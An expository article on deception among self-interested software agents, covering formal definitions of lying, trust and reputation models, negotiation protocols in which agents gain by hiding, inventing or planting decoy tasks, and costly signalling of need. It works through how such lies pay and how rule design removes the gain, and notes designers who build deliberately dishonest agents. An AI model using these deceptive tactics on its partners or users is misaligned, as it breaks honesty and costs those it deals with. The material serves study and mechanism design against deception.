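# Deception to obtain help among self-interested agents, and how trust models respond

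## Help, deception and trust among agents with their own goals

A multi-agent system is a group of agents (programs, robots or people) that act in the same environment and affect one another's work. An agent can often get a job done with less effort by asking another agent to do it. If the two have different goals, the agent asking for help may gain by misrepresenting its situation.

Suppose two agents in a warehouse each control one robot. Agent A has to get a crate to the loading dock, which its robot could do in ten minutes. A falsely tells agent B that its robot's lifting motor is broken and that the crate will miss its truck. B sends its own robot from the far side of the building and loses fifteen minutes. A saves ten, so together they are five minutes worse off than if A's robot had carried the crate.

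Both agents are self-interested, meaning that each acts to advance its own goals and helps only when it expects to gain by it. A is the requester, which asks for help, and B is the helper, which decides whether to bear the cost of giving it. *Believing others* (Sen, 2002), a study of delivery agents that trade favours, uses the term "cooperation possibility" for a situation in which the helper's cost, c, is less than the requester's saving, v. In the warehouse c was 15 and v was only 10, so there was no cooperation possibility. B thought there was one because a missed truck would have cost A perhaps an hour. B knows c well enough, but it has little besides A's word for estimating v.

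Even when v > c, a self-interested B has no reason to carry the crate if that is the only exchange. Sen (1996) points out in *Reciprocity* that repeated exchanges can provide one. Suppose each agent can occasionally save the other ten minutes by spending three of its own. After one favour in each direction, both are seven minutes ahead. The agents could also pay each other in money, but Sen prefers trading time because idle time, unlike money, cannot be stored. An exploiter, an agent that accepts help and does not return it, does better in the short run because it gains the ten minutes without ever spending the three. It gives a false prospect of a return, although the cooperation possibility is real.

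### Why early systems assumed benevolence

Early researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the field in which work on multi-agent systems began, had little reason to worry about deception. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed that virtually all of these researchers gave their agents identical or non-conflicting goals. Such agents share what they know and carry out any task another requests. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the benevolent agent assumption. It was sensible for its purpose, since designers usually wanted efficiency and built a team for one job in the hope that it would finish sooner than a single agent. When every agent wants the same outcome, none gains from a false report about workload, which only makes the division of labour worse.

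The assumption fails once agents work for different owners. Rosenschein and Genesereth give the examples of an automated secretary that has to schedule a meeting with someone else's secretary while following its own owner's wishes, and of autonomous vehicles from two allied armies that meet in the field. Their alternative uses game theory's payoff matrix, a table of what each agent gets from each combination of moves. Each agent names the joint outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, an arbiter picks an outcome from the overlap, and every agent must carry out its part. This deals with conflicting interests, but the trick in the warehouse could hardly occur in this model, because it takes the payoffs as given and makes the deal binding.

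Open systems, in which agents built by different people come and go without central control, offer neither protection. Benevolent agents fare badly there. In earlier experiments that Sen recalls, agents that always helped when asked performed poorly in mixed groups because selfish agents exploited them. Castelfranchi, in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, expected even respectable software to deceive. An owner who sends an agent to an online auction does not want it to bid what an item is worth if a lower bid could win. A low bid may not be deception, though, depending on how deception is defined.

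### Deception, lies and concealment

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies by making a statement they believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A statement can therefore be a lie even if it turns out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells the guards that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. A statement can also be a lie if nobody believes it.

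Unlike lying, deceiving requires that the victim actually have a false belief, but it doesn't require a statement. The encyclopedia's examples include packing a bag, as if for a holiday, to catch a thief. Deception is intentionally causing or maintaining a false belief in another agent, by speech, action or silence. A lie is an attempt to deceive, whether or not it succeeds, by explicitly stating something the speaker believes false. Concealment is deception by silence, in which an agent withholds information because it would correct the other's false belief.

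Agent A lied, but it could have deceived B in other ways. It could have parked the robot with a warning light on and let B conclude that the robot was broken. It could have said truthfully that the motor failed that morning and left out that it had worked since noon, which philosophers call a half-truth or a palter. Or, if B already thought the robot was broken, A could have left that belief uncorrected. The low bid at the auction states nothing about what the good is worth to the bidder, but the bidder still deceives without lying if it intends the seller to take the bid for the most it would pay, and the seller does.

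Logicians have written these distinctions down. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews the attempts, and the most successful come from the computer scientist Chiaki Sakama and colleagues. Let C(i,j,p) mean that agent i communicates p to agent j, B(i,p) that i believes p, and I(i,x) that i intends x to be the case. The signs ¬ and ∧ stand for "not" and "and". Then:

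- i lies to j about p: C(i,j,p) ∧ B(i,¬p) ∧ I(i,B(j,p))
- i withholds the truth about p from j: ¬C(i,j,¬p) ∧ B(i,¬p) ∧ I(i,B(j,p))

Only the first term differs. The last term excludes innocent silence, because an agent that never mentions its workload when nobody has asked has no intention about what others believe. Deception itself was harder to formalise. Heidenreich found no definition that met every condition he took from the philosophers. The definitions most often lacked the evidence condition, which requires the victim to form the belief because of something the deceiver supplied. For example, an estate agent who dresses to look experienced has not deceived a customer who thinks he is experienced only because a friend told her so.

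One of Sakama's versions shows how little is needed to talk of a program's beliefs and intentions. The agent stores a body of knowledge, K. When K does not support what the agent wants to convey, it speaks as if from an altered copy of K, with some items removed and perhaps some invented ones added. The agent is lying if K contradicts at least one invented item, and withholding if it has only removed items. Anyone who can read the program's memory can check which it did.

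Sakama also has agents prefer telling the truth to withholding information, and withholding information to lying. Lying comes last because a liar's later statements have to fit the lie, and a program that lies to several partners has to keep a record of what it told each. In research on agents run by large language models, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise takes deception to include false claims, hidden information and speech that merely encourages a wrong belief.

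### What a requester can misstate

A requester can misstate its workload, saying it has ten deliveries left when it has two. It can exaggerate its need by falsely reporting a nearly empty battery. It can also understate its ability, as A did. In the simulated world GOLEM, agents choose such lies by reasoning about the helper's mind. Each of these lies inflates v, so that a favour looks worth doing when it isn't, or more urgent than someone else's.

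An agent that falsely claims it will reciprocate raises what the helper expects to get back without changing v. This deception is also the hardest to check in time. B could in principle send someone to look at A's motor or count A's crates, but when B decides, there may be nothing to inspect that would show whether A will return the favour next week.

A requester can also lie about other agents. If A tells B that agent C never returns favours, B may turn C away and have more time for A. An agent that reports its experience of another agent is called a witness, and Sen notes that a selfish witness may find it useful to disparage others to look more trustworthy by comparison.

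### What trust consists of

B relies on A both for information about the motor and to return the favour later. *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Firozabadi, 1999), a report on a 1998 workshop about deception and fraud in agent societies, distinguishes these two kinds of reliance. The logician Robert Demolombe, who spoke at the workshop, described several properties of information sources. A sincere agent believes what it says, a credible agent's beliefs are true, and a cooperative agent tells what it believes. An agent that lies lacks sincerity, one that conceals its beliefs lacks cooperativity, and an honest agent with a faulty motor sensor lacks only credibility. B may find it hard to tell the liar from the agent with the faulty sensor, because in both cases it learns only that the motor was fine.

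*Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) treats trust in an agent to do something as a state of mind with specific ingredients ("MAS" stands for multi-agent systems). The table applies these ingredients to an example in which B hopes A will carry a crate for it next week.

| Ingredient | What the trusting agent wants or believes | In B's case |
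|---|---|---|
| Goal | It wants some result | B wants its crate at the dock |
| Competence | The other can produce the result | A's robot can lift the crate |
| Disposition | The other will in fact do it | A's robot will come |
| Dependence | It needs the other, or does better by relying on it | B's own robot will be far away |
| Willingness | The other intends to do it | A means to return the favour |
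| Persistence | The intention is stable and meets no conflicting one | A will keep to it when its own work piles up |
| Self-confidence | The other knows that it can do it | A knows its robot is fit for the job |

The first four beliefs in the table would be enough for trust in a tool. The last three spell out what disposition means for agents with their own intentions. On this account, even holding all seven does not amount to trust until B also decides to delegate, which means it stops looking for another carrier, gives up the idea of fetching the crate itself, and pursues its goal through A. That is why Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust a bet. The surer B is of these beliefs, the higher its degree of trust, which in turn influences its decision to delegate.

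Claiming a broken motor makes A appear to need help more, but it also lowers B's belief in A's competence, and a partner that can never lift anything can never return the help. If the helper expects something in return, A therefore gains more by claiming that it is only temporarily unable to lift.

Some of the workshop's participants objected that people do not really trust the agents to which they delegate and want a contract for protection. Castelfranchi and Falcone answered that an agent with a contract instead trusts an authority to monitor and punish, and trusts its partner to respect or fear that authority. This seems right, and it means a helper with a contract can still lose if the authority cannot detect the breach.

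Trust is also what a deceiver needs. At the same workshop Firozabadi and Andrew Jones argued that a deception succeeds only if the victim trusts the deceiver in that respect. Let E(a,m) mean that agent a brings about m, say the sending of a message, and let "⇒b" mean "counts for b as sufficient evidence that". As Falcone and Firozabadi give it, a deceitful act by a towards b has this form:

¬B(a,p) ∧ E(a,B(b,E(a,m))) ∧ B(a, E(a,m) ⇒b p)

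In words, a does not believe p, a gets b to believe that a sent m, and a believes that b will take its sending m as enough evidence for p. The last part is only a's belief, so the attempt fails if a is wrong about it, and the same message may fail with another listener or from another sender. The respect in which b trusts a also matters. B may take A's word about delivery times but ignore everything A says about motors, so a lie about motors would gain A nothing.

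How much this establishes depends on how weak a sense of "trust" one accepts. In the formula, b trusts a if b treats a's act as sufficient evidence. By that definition, the thief who watches the householder pack a bag trusts the householder, which is an odd use of the word. The formula also doesn't fit evidence that the victim never traces to the deceiver, as when A pours oil under its robot and B takes the puddle for a leak. The point does hold for messages, so if a helper never believes requesters, their lies can't deceive it, but it also misses every possibility for cooperation that it could learn of only from them.

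### The beta reputation estimate

A helper that wants to go on helping has to decide how far to trust each requester. A trust model turns experience and reports into an estimate of how far to rely on an agent. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, built an early one for artificial agents. It represents trust as a number from −1, which means total distrust, up to but not including 1. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) explains that Marsh excluded 1 because it would mean blind trust, which he did not consider trust because it involves no reasoning about the situation.

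The simplest model with a basis in statistics is that of Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online trade. Suppose an agent behaves well with some fixed but unknown probability, and that before any experience every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r good and s bad experiences, the probability follows a beta distribution with parameters r+1 and s+1, and its mean is

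(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A helper can estimate an agent's trustworthiness by adding 1 to its count of good experiences with that agent and dividing by its total experiences plus 2. With no experience, the estimate is 1/2. Seven good experiences and one bad give 8/10, or 0.8, and eight good and two bad give 9/12, or 0.75. The added 1 and 2 act like one imaginary good experience and one imaginary bad one, and they keep a newcomer with a single good deed from scoring 100%. When the helper adds other agents' counts to its own, the estimate becomes a reputation, an estimate based on what others report about the agent.

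Two good experiences and no bad ones also give 0.75. A helper that keeps only the mean can't distinguish this record from one of eight good experiences and two bad ones, although the full distributions have different standard deviations, about 0.19 for the short record and 0.12 for the long one. The mean also ignores the order of experiences. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, which multiplies the weight of older experiences by a number below 1 at each step. With a factor of 0.8, eight good experiences followed by two bad ones give about 0.57, and two bad followed by eight good give about 0.80.

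No such adjustment shows why an agent behaved as it did. B's two bad experiences with A might have happened because a motor really did fail, or because A refused to help when it had better things to do. A failed motor bears on A's competence and a refusal on its willingness, so B should respond to them differently, perhaps by waiting for the repair if the motor failed and by refusing A's next request if A was unwilling. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues similarly object that reducing trust and reputation to numbers loses important properties, and they build both notions from Castelfranchi and Falcone's ingredients instead.

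It is also hard to tell why an agent behaves well. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 US dollars. Two of them had good ratings, earned by praising each other and by making earlier honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. The honest sales were real and belonged in the count, but the formula treats them as draws from a fixed probability, when these sellers were building a reputation to use in a single fraud.

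The counts also include only what the helper noticed. If B never learns that A's motor was working, it has no reason to record the crate as a bad experience, and its estimate of A does not fall.

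## Negotiating agents that lie about how much work they have

In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) looked for negotiation rules under which an agent would gain nothing by misstating its workload, even if the other agent could never discover the lie. In their model, each agent may know only its own workload and have to rely on what the other agent reports.

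### The postmen problem

Two agents, A and B, are at a post office, each with its own bag of letters. Each has to deliver its letters and then return. Their work is measured only in metres walked, since an agent can carry any number of letters. Before setting out, they may exchange letters. If A has to pass one of B's addresses anyway, taking B's letter adds nothing to A's walk and may save B a long one. Each agent is therefore both a possible requester and a possible helper.

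A deal is a division of all the letters into two piles, one for each agent. Its utility to an agent is the walking it saves:

utility = cost of delivering its own letters alone − cost of delivering its pile under the deal

The cost of a pile is the length of the shortest round trip that delivers it. If the agents fail to agree, each delivers its own letters and gets a utility of 0. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this outcome the conflict deal. A self-interested agent rejects any deal that gives it a utility below 0. Settling on a deal also makes no sense if another would be better for one agent and no worse for the other. The remaining deals form the negotiation set.

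The agents choose from this set by a concession protocol. At each step, both propose a deal at the same time. An agent may repeat its last proposal or offer the other agent more, but it can't withdraw a concession. They reach agreement when one agent offers the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would give it. If neither concedes, they get the conflict deal.

To decide who should concede, Zlotkin and Rosenschein use a measure from the economist Frederik Zeuthen:

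risk = utility lost by accepting the other's proposal / utility lost by a conflict

An agent whose risk is close to 1 has little to lose by standing firm. The agent with the lower risk therefore concedes, by just enough to make the other agent concede next, and if the risks are equal both concede. The game theorist John Harsanyi had shown that two agents following this strategy reach the deal with the largest product of utilities. For a given total, the product is larger when the split is more even, since 4 × 4 is more than 6 × 2. At the last step, an agent that expects the other to concede does better by standing firm, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein have both agents decide at random, with calculated probabilities, whether to concede.

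All this requires each agent to know what is in the other's bag. If the bags are closed, the agents first announce their lists of letters simultaneously and then negotiate as if both lists were true. Zlotkin and Rosenschein ask whether A could gain by announcing a false list when B is honest and A knows which letters B has.

### A hidden letter

In their first example, the post office is on a ring-shaped road 8 metres long, with seven addresses spaced a metre apart and numbered 1 to 7 in order around the ring. A has one letter each for addresses 1 and 5, and B has one for address 4, directly opposite the post office. Working alone, each would have to walk 8 metres, but one agent could deliver all three letters in a single walk around the ring.

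If both are honest, the only sensible deals have one agent walk the ring with all the letters while the other stays behind. The walker's utility is 0 and the other agent's is 8. Each first proposes that the other walk. Their risks are equal, so both concede and they toss a coin, which gives each an expected utility of 4.

Now suppose A leaves the letter for address 1 off its list. With only address 5 to visit, A seems to need to walk just 6 metres, so B can't expect it to accept an 8-metre walk. The only deal left in the negotiation set is for B to take the letters for addresses 4 and 5. B then walks 8 metres, as far as it would have walked alone, and A walks 2 metres to deliver its hidden letter. A's utility rises from 4 to 6, and B's falls from 4 to 0. Together they walk 10 metres instead of 8, so the pair is worse off, as in the warehouse.

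A lied rather than just withholding information, because it presented an incomplete list as its whole workload. Here it understated its need for help, whereas in the warehouse it exaggerated it. Seeming to need little help can be an advantage when agents bargain over shared work, because the agent can then refuse more of the deals that would give it a heavy load.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this lie safe because nothing in the deal requires A to show or hand over the hidden letter, and they assume that false information can be discovered only during the negotiation. Without that assumption, the lie would be less safe, because B might pass address 1 on its way back from address 4. The return is 4 metres by either side of the ring, and one side goes past address 1.

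### A phantom letter

An agent can also claim work that it doesn't have. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, give a simple version of their 1989 example in which the liar gains the same amount. Two roads leave the post office, one to an address 2 metres away and the other to an address 1 metre away. Each agent has one letter for each address and would travel 6 metres to deliver both alone. Honest agents take one road each and toss a coin to decide who gets the shorter one. The agent on the short road has a utility of 4 and the agent on the long road a utility of 2, so each has an expected utility of 3.

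A then claims to have another letter, for an address 3 metres beyond the nearer one. B would have to walk 8 metres to get there and back, more than it would walk alone, so B can't take that road. A has to take it, and B takes the other road, which is actually longer. A walks 1 metre, delivers the real letters and turns round. A now gets 4 for certain and B gets 2.

The agents still walk 6 metres in total, so this lie only shifts utility from B to A. It is also safe for A, because A keeps the phantom letter in its own pile and B cannot check whether A delivered it.

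### Deciding by a weighted coin

Both lies work because there are only a few ways to divide the letters, and a false list can rule out the ones the liar dislikes. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore let the agents bargain over probabilities too. In a mixed deal, the agents divide the letters into two piles and agree on the probability that A gets the first pile and B the second, rather than the reverse. An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one pile holds every letter.

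Let a and b be the costs of A's and B's announced lists, and t the cost of delivering everything on both lists in one trip. Under an all-or-nothing deal, the largest product of utilities comes from dividing the apparent saving equally. A then does all the work with probability

p = (t + a − b) / 2t

and each agent has an apparent utility of (a + b − t) / 2. For honest agents on the ring, a, b and t are all 8, so p is 1/2 and each expects 4, as before.

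If A hides the letter for address 1, a falls to 6 and p to 3/8. A therefore walks the ring less often, which saves it 1 metre on average. But in the other 5/8 of cases it has to make a separate 2-metre trip to deliver the hidden letter, which adds 1.25 metres on average. Its expected utility is 3.75, slightly less than the 4 it would get by being honest. B's expected utility falls further, from 4 to 3. The coin therefore removes A's reason to lie, but it would not fully protect B if A lied anyway.

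The phantom letter does worse. A appears to need 12 metres and B needs 6, while delivering everything appears to take 12, so A has to do all the work with probability 3/4. A actually walks only 6 metres when that happens, so its expected utility is 1.5, half of what it would get by being honest. In the other quarter of cases, B has to carry everything and asks A for the phantom letter, which A cannot hand over.

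Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that if agents negotiating over mixed deals always settle on an all-or-nothing deal, no safe lie benefits the liar. Truth-telling is then in equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by lying if the other is honest. For this they also assume that:

- each agent can verify that the other carries out what it agreed to do;
- false information comes to light during the negotiation or not at all;
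- the penalty for a discovered lie is unlimited.

The unlimited penalty deters lies that might be exposed, since it outweighs any gain even if the chance of exposure is tiny. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured that the theorem would hold for all mixed deals, not just all-or-nothing deals. They later showed that the conjecture was false and that the theorem itself needed another condition.

### Decoys, and why the conjecture failed

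The missing condition concerns decoy letters, which are false work that the liar can produce if asked. For example, A could claim to have a letter for some address and, if B had to carry it, quickly write one. B would find nothing missing, so A would not be penalized.

In the 1996 example, every stretch of road is 1 metre long. A has letters for four addresses on a 6-metre loop. B has letters for two addresses off this loop and would travel 4 metres to deliver them alone. One 7-metre round trip passes all six addresses, so honest agents agree that A will do all the work with probability 9/14, and each expects to save 1.5 metres. A now adds a decoy letter for a fifth address on its loop. A's shortest trip already passes this address, so A still appears to need 6 metres to deliver its letters alone. But the 7-metre trip misses the address, and a trip that includes it takes 9 metres.

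With the decoy on the list, A does all the work with probability 11/18, slightly less than before. B's expected utility falls to 0.5, partly because B has to deliver the decoy when its turn comes. A never delivers it, and walks 7 metres with probability 11/18, for an expected utility of about 1.72.

A could construct this lie without knowing B's letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent only needs to know that its own letters take a longer route to deliver than the other agent's. Decoys placed along its own shortest route may then help it and can never hurt it. This makes the decoy a more practical threat than the other two lies, since in those examples A had to know which deals its false list would rule out.

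*The case of the lying postman* (1993), a follow-up to the 1989 paper, showed that the conjecture fails for hidden letters, because an agent can gain by hiding letters when the agents negotiate over mixed deals. An example from 1996 has six addresses, each 1 metre from the post office on its own road. Each agent has letters for five addresses, four of which they share. Each would walk 10 metres to deliver its own letters (a and b), and delivering all the letters takes 12 metres (t). Honest agents each expect to save 4 metres.

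Suppose A hides its letter for one of the shared addresses. Its announced cost drops to 8, while t stays at 12 because B also has a letter for that address. The agents may now agree on a mixed deal with one pile for two addresses, including the hidden one, and another for the other four. A gets the small pile with probability 3/4, and can then deliver its hidden letter along with B's. In the remaining quarter of cases, it gets the large pile and needs an extra 2-metre trip to deliver the hidden letter. Its expected utility is therefore 10 − ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 10 = 4.5, compared with about 3.83 for the same lie under an all-or-nothing deal.

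The restriction to all-or-nothing deals therefore deters hiding, which randomness alone does not do. The restriction does not increase expected walking, because some all-or-nothing deal always does as well as the best mixed deal. It may make the deliveries take longer, since two agents working in parallel could finish sooner than one that carries every letter. If both had to wait at the post office until the last delivery, they might prefer to divide the work.

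### Which lies can pay in which domain

Other kinds of work can be shared in the same way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a task-oriented domain by a set of tasks, a list of agents and a cost for every set of tasks. The cost is the same whichever agent does the work, and adding tasks never lowers it. Each agent can complete its own tasks without interference from the others. They distinguish three classes of domain by how costs combine:

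- **Subadditive:** cost(X ∪ Y) ≤ cost(X) + cost(Y). Doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. The postmen satisfy this because they return to the post office. If they didn't have to return, two addresses 1 metre away in opposite directions would cost 1 each but 3 together.
- **Concave:** cost(Y ∪ Z) − cost(Y) ≤ cost(X ∪ Z) − cost(X) whenever Y contains all of X. Extra tasks never add more to a larger workload than to a smaller one within it. This holds for postmen if the roads form no loops, and for agents that query a common database and can share partial results.
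- **Modular:** cost(X ∪ Y) = cost(X) + cost(Y) − cost(X ∩ Y). Combining workloads saves only the cost of the tasks they have in common. An example is sending faxes when the only cost is for connecting to each number.

Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive. The decoy example is not concave, because the false letter added 2 metres to the combined trip but nothing to A's own trip.

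The table shows which lies can benefit the liar when two agents negotiate under rules that pick the deal with the largest product of utilities. "Can pay" means the liar gains in at least one situation in some domain of that class. "Never" means the liar doesn't gain in any situation in any domain of that class.

| Domain | Kind of deal | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
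| Subadditive | Without a coin | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never | Not with a high enough penalty | Can pay |
| Subadditive | Any mixed deal | Can pay | Not with a high enough penalty | Can pay |
| Concave | Without a coin | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never | Never | Never |
| Concave | Any mixed deal | Can pay | Never | Never |
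| Modular | Without a coin | Can pay | Never | Never |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never | Never | Never |
| Modular | Any mixed deal | Can pay | Never | Never |

Under mixed deals in a concave domain, an agent never gains by announcing a decoy. B's utility is (a + b − t) / 2, where a and b are the agents' announced costs and t is the cost of their combined workload. A decoy from A raises a by at least as much as it raises t, because A's own letters are part of the combined workload. B therefore gets at least as much as it would have got from an honest A. The decoy can't increase the two agents' total real saving, since false work saves nobody any walking, so A can't get more.

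Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine engineers from several companies meeting to agree on rules for their agents. If the engineers know that their domain is concave, they can choose all-or-nothing deals. No combination of hidden, phantom and decoy tasks will then benefit a liar, so none of the engineers would have a reason to build a dishonest agent. In a domain that is only subadditive, they would also have to stop agents from manufacturing tasks, perhaps by having a third party stamp every letter.

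### When the other agent does the hidden work

Hiding a letter doesn't help A under an all-or-nothing deal, because A still has to deliver it. This reasoning doesn't hold when one agent's actions can accidentally achieve another's goal. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) studied a world of stacked blocks, where moving a block for one purpose may help or obstruct another. They found that some lies in this world benefit the liar.

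Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example of such a lie in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. The blocks stand in numbered slots, and picking up or putting down a block counts as one operation. Agent A wants the black block on top of a gray one in slot 2, and agent B wants the white block on top of a gray one in slot 1. An agent working alone would need 8 operations to achieve either goal. Together, they can achieve both goals in 8 operations if one agent lifts the black block out of the way and later puts it down while the other does the remaining six. They toss a coin for the easier role, and each has an expected utility of 4.

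Suppose A claims that it would be satisfied with the black block on any block in slot 2. It could do that alone with 2 operations, so it won't agree to do more than 2 in a joint plan, and B has to take the harder role. The only arrangement that satisfies both B's goal and A's pretended one is the arrangement A really wanted. A's utility is 6 and B's is 2. A weighted coin doesn't prevent this, because A has no hidden work left to do afterwards. A benefits from the lie under every kind of deal that Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider.

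Lying can benefit an agent even if the agents' goals are incompatible. In another example, A wants the two blocks in one slot reversed and those in another left alone, and B wants the opposite. One agent needs 8 operations to reverse a stack alone, but two agents working together need only 2 each. They can toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue and then work on it together. The winner gains 8 − 2 = 6 and the loser loses 2, so each agent's expected utility is ½ × 6 − ½ × 2 = 2. If A pretends that an arrangement that takes fewer operations would also satisfy it, A appears to have less to gain from the deal. The agents then weight the coin so that A's goal is chosen with probability 4/7, and A's real expected utility rises to about 2.57.

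Zlotkin and Rosenschein found no rules that make honesty the best policy in this kind of domain when agents' goals are private. They had only partial success when agents know each other's goals but not how much each goal is worth to the other, as when two agents meet at opposite ends of a narrow bridge. Each gains by understating its goal's worth, because an agent willing to do little is given less of the work. If both understate too far, they miss a deal that would have helped both. When both claim that their goals are not worth the effort of acting alone, a strict rule would refuse any deal, while a tolerant rule would let them keep negotiating. The strict rule proved more stable and the tolerant one more efficient, but neither gave agents a reason to declare the true worth.

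### More than two agents

In *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, Yagodnick and Rosenschein extend the postmen example to groups of any size. The same lies can benefit the liar under the same kinds of deal, so the table still applies. The difficulty is keeping the group together.

In one example, two agents have letters for the same two addresses and would each walk 8 metres alone. A third agent has a letter for an address on a different road and would walk 6 metres. Delivering everything takes 14 metres, which saves 22 − 14 = 8. Under the rules, the agents share this saving equally, so each gets 2⅔. But the saving comes entirely from the overlap between the first two agents' deliveries. Together those two get 5⅓, and they could have all 8 by making a deal without the third.

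The third agent gains without lying, because it receives an equal share despite contributing nothing. Yagodnick and Rosenschein assume that the full group forms. In this example, unless something binds the members to the group, the first two agents have good reason to leave before the question of honest lists arises.

### The remedy in open systems

In open systems, rules that make lying unprofitable have an advantage over trust models, which help little when two agents first meet. Under such rules, B needs no past experience with A and no reports from witnesses, and a newcomer has the same reason to be honest as a long-standing member. Zlotkin and Rosenschein argue that this kind of stability matters most when the population keeps changing.

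However, the model assumes that an agent does whatever it agreed to do, so someone has to enforce the rules, and an open system is weakest at enforcement. Without it, an agent that lost the toss could accept all the letters and throw B's away. B also has to trust the coin and, as Castelfranchi and Falcone argued about contracts, whoever supervises the deal.

A penalty can deter lying without being unlimited. In the decoy example, if A can't write the extra letter after all, B would have to carry the letters, and would expose the lie, in 7 cases out of 18. If the deal otherwise stood, a fine equivalent to about 0.6 metres of walking would cancel A's expected gain of 0.22. Smaller chances of exposure would require larger fines. But no fine works against an agent that can leave without paying and come back under another name, and an unlimited fine would also ruin an honest agent that had mislaid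 a letter.

The model also assumes that both agents have the same map and that any set of letters takes the same work to deliver, whichever agent delivers it. A could not claim in this model that its motor was broken, because that claim concerns its ability and not its list of tasks. The engineers must also know which class their domain belongs to. If new roads created a loop in a network that had none, an agent could start to benefit from decoys even though the rules had not changed.

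A designer may choose to build agents that lie when the negotiation rules make lying profitable. *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation among Dishonest Agents* (Sakama, Son and Pontelli, 2011) provides a logical framework for such agents. They store intentionally false or inaccurate information alongside their knowledge and can use it in a negotiation to get the outcome they want.

A helper could try to protect itself by estimating how honest each partner is, but safe lies would inflate the estimate. On the ring, A kept its side of the deal and B walked no further than it would have alone, so B would have recorded a good experience. After eight such encounters, B's beta estimate of A's honesty would be 0.9, although A had cheated it every time. Changing the rules avoids this problem because it removes the gain from lying, whether or not B finds out. It works only if the agents bargain under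 rules that both have accepted. A requester that asks for a favour submits no list and tosses no coin, so the helper needs some other reason to believe it, such as something the requester must give up in order to ask, or the prospect of future exchanges.

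## Signals of need and how false claims are kept in check

If asking for help costs nothing, an agent that doesn't need help can ask as easily as one that does. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that when two animals' interests conflict, a signal between them has to be costly to be reliable. This idea, the handicap principle, originally applied to mate choice. In 1991 the biologist John Maynard Smith applied it to requests for help in a small model called the Sir Philip Sidney game.

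Sidney, a sixteenth-century English statesman, was wounded in battle and gave his flask of water to a comrade, saying "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine". In the game, a helper (biologists say "donor") holds a flask that only one agent can drink. The requester is either needy or healthy, and only the requester knows which. It asks for the water or stays silent, and the helper then gives the water or keeps it.

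### What an honest request has to cost

An agent that drinks the water has a payoff of 1, which can stand for certain survival. Four quantities determine the other payoffs:

- a is what a needy requester loses by going without the water.
- b is what a healthy requester loses by going without it, which is less than a.
- d is what the helper loses by giving the water away.
- c is what the requester pays to ask, whether or not it gets the water. (In the warehouse, c was the helper's cost.)

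Each agent also has a stake, k, in the other's welfare, so its score is its own payoff plus k times the other agent's payoff. Among relatives, k measures how closely related they are, and for a parent and child it is 0.5. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, note that agents who aren't relatives can also have such a stake if they have an interest in each other's survival, as two mates do. Two companies' agents might have a similar stake if each company owned part of the other.

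A helper that gives the water to a needy requester scores (1 − d) + k. If it keeps the water, it scores 1 + k(1 − a). Giving is therefore at least as good when d ≤ ka. With a healthy requester, b takes the place of a, and keeping the water is at least as good when kb ≤ d. The cost of asking makes no difference here, because the requester has already paid it. The helper wants to give to the needy and refuse the healthy if

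kb ≤ d ≤ ka

Now suppose the helper gives the water to any requester that asks and to no other. A needy requester scores (1 − c) + k(1 − d) if it asks and (1 − a) + k if it stays silent, so it is willing to ask when c ≤ a − kd. A healthy one is willing to stay silent when c ≥ b − kd. The term kd appears because the requester has a stake in the helper and so shares its loss. Requests are honest if

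b − kd ≤ c ≤ a − kd

For example, let a = 0.9, b = 0.6, d = 0.4 and k = 0.5. Then kb is 0.3 and ka is 0.45, so the helper, who loses 0.4 by helping, wants to help only the needy. Asking lowers the payoff of both kinds of requester by the same amount, which has to be between 0.4 and 0.7 so that only the needy one values the water enough to ask. If the reduction were 0.3, a healthy requester would still gain 0.1 by asking, and if it were 0.8, a needy one would lose 0.1.

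Giving the water to a healthy requester would also be a cooperation possibility in Sen's sense, since the helper loses 0.4 and the requester gains 0.6. The helper refuses because it counts only half of the requester's gain, or 0.3, which is less than its own loss. An honest request thus protects the helper's interests, which differ from the pair's.

### When a request can be free

If b ≤ kd, a healthy requester has no reason to ask, even when asking does it no harm. In the example, this would be true if a healthy requester lost only 0.1 by going without water. It would gain 0.1 by taking the water but lose 0.2 through its stake in the helper's loss. Maynard Smith recalled in an interview that he had not thought of this until he built the model. The soldier would benefit from asking exactly when Sidney would benefit from giving him the bottle, so the soldier would have no reason to lie.

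With b back at 0.6 and no penalty for asking, requests become cheap talk, meaning messages that anyone can send without loss or commitment. Every healthy requester would ask, so the helper would learn nothing from a request.

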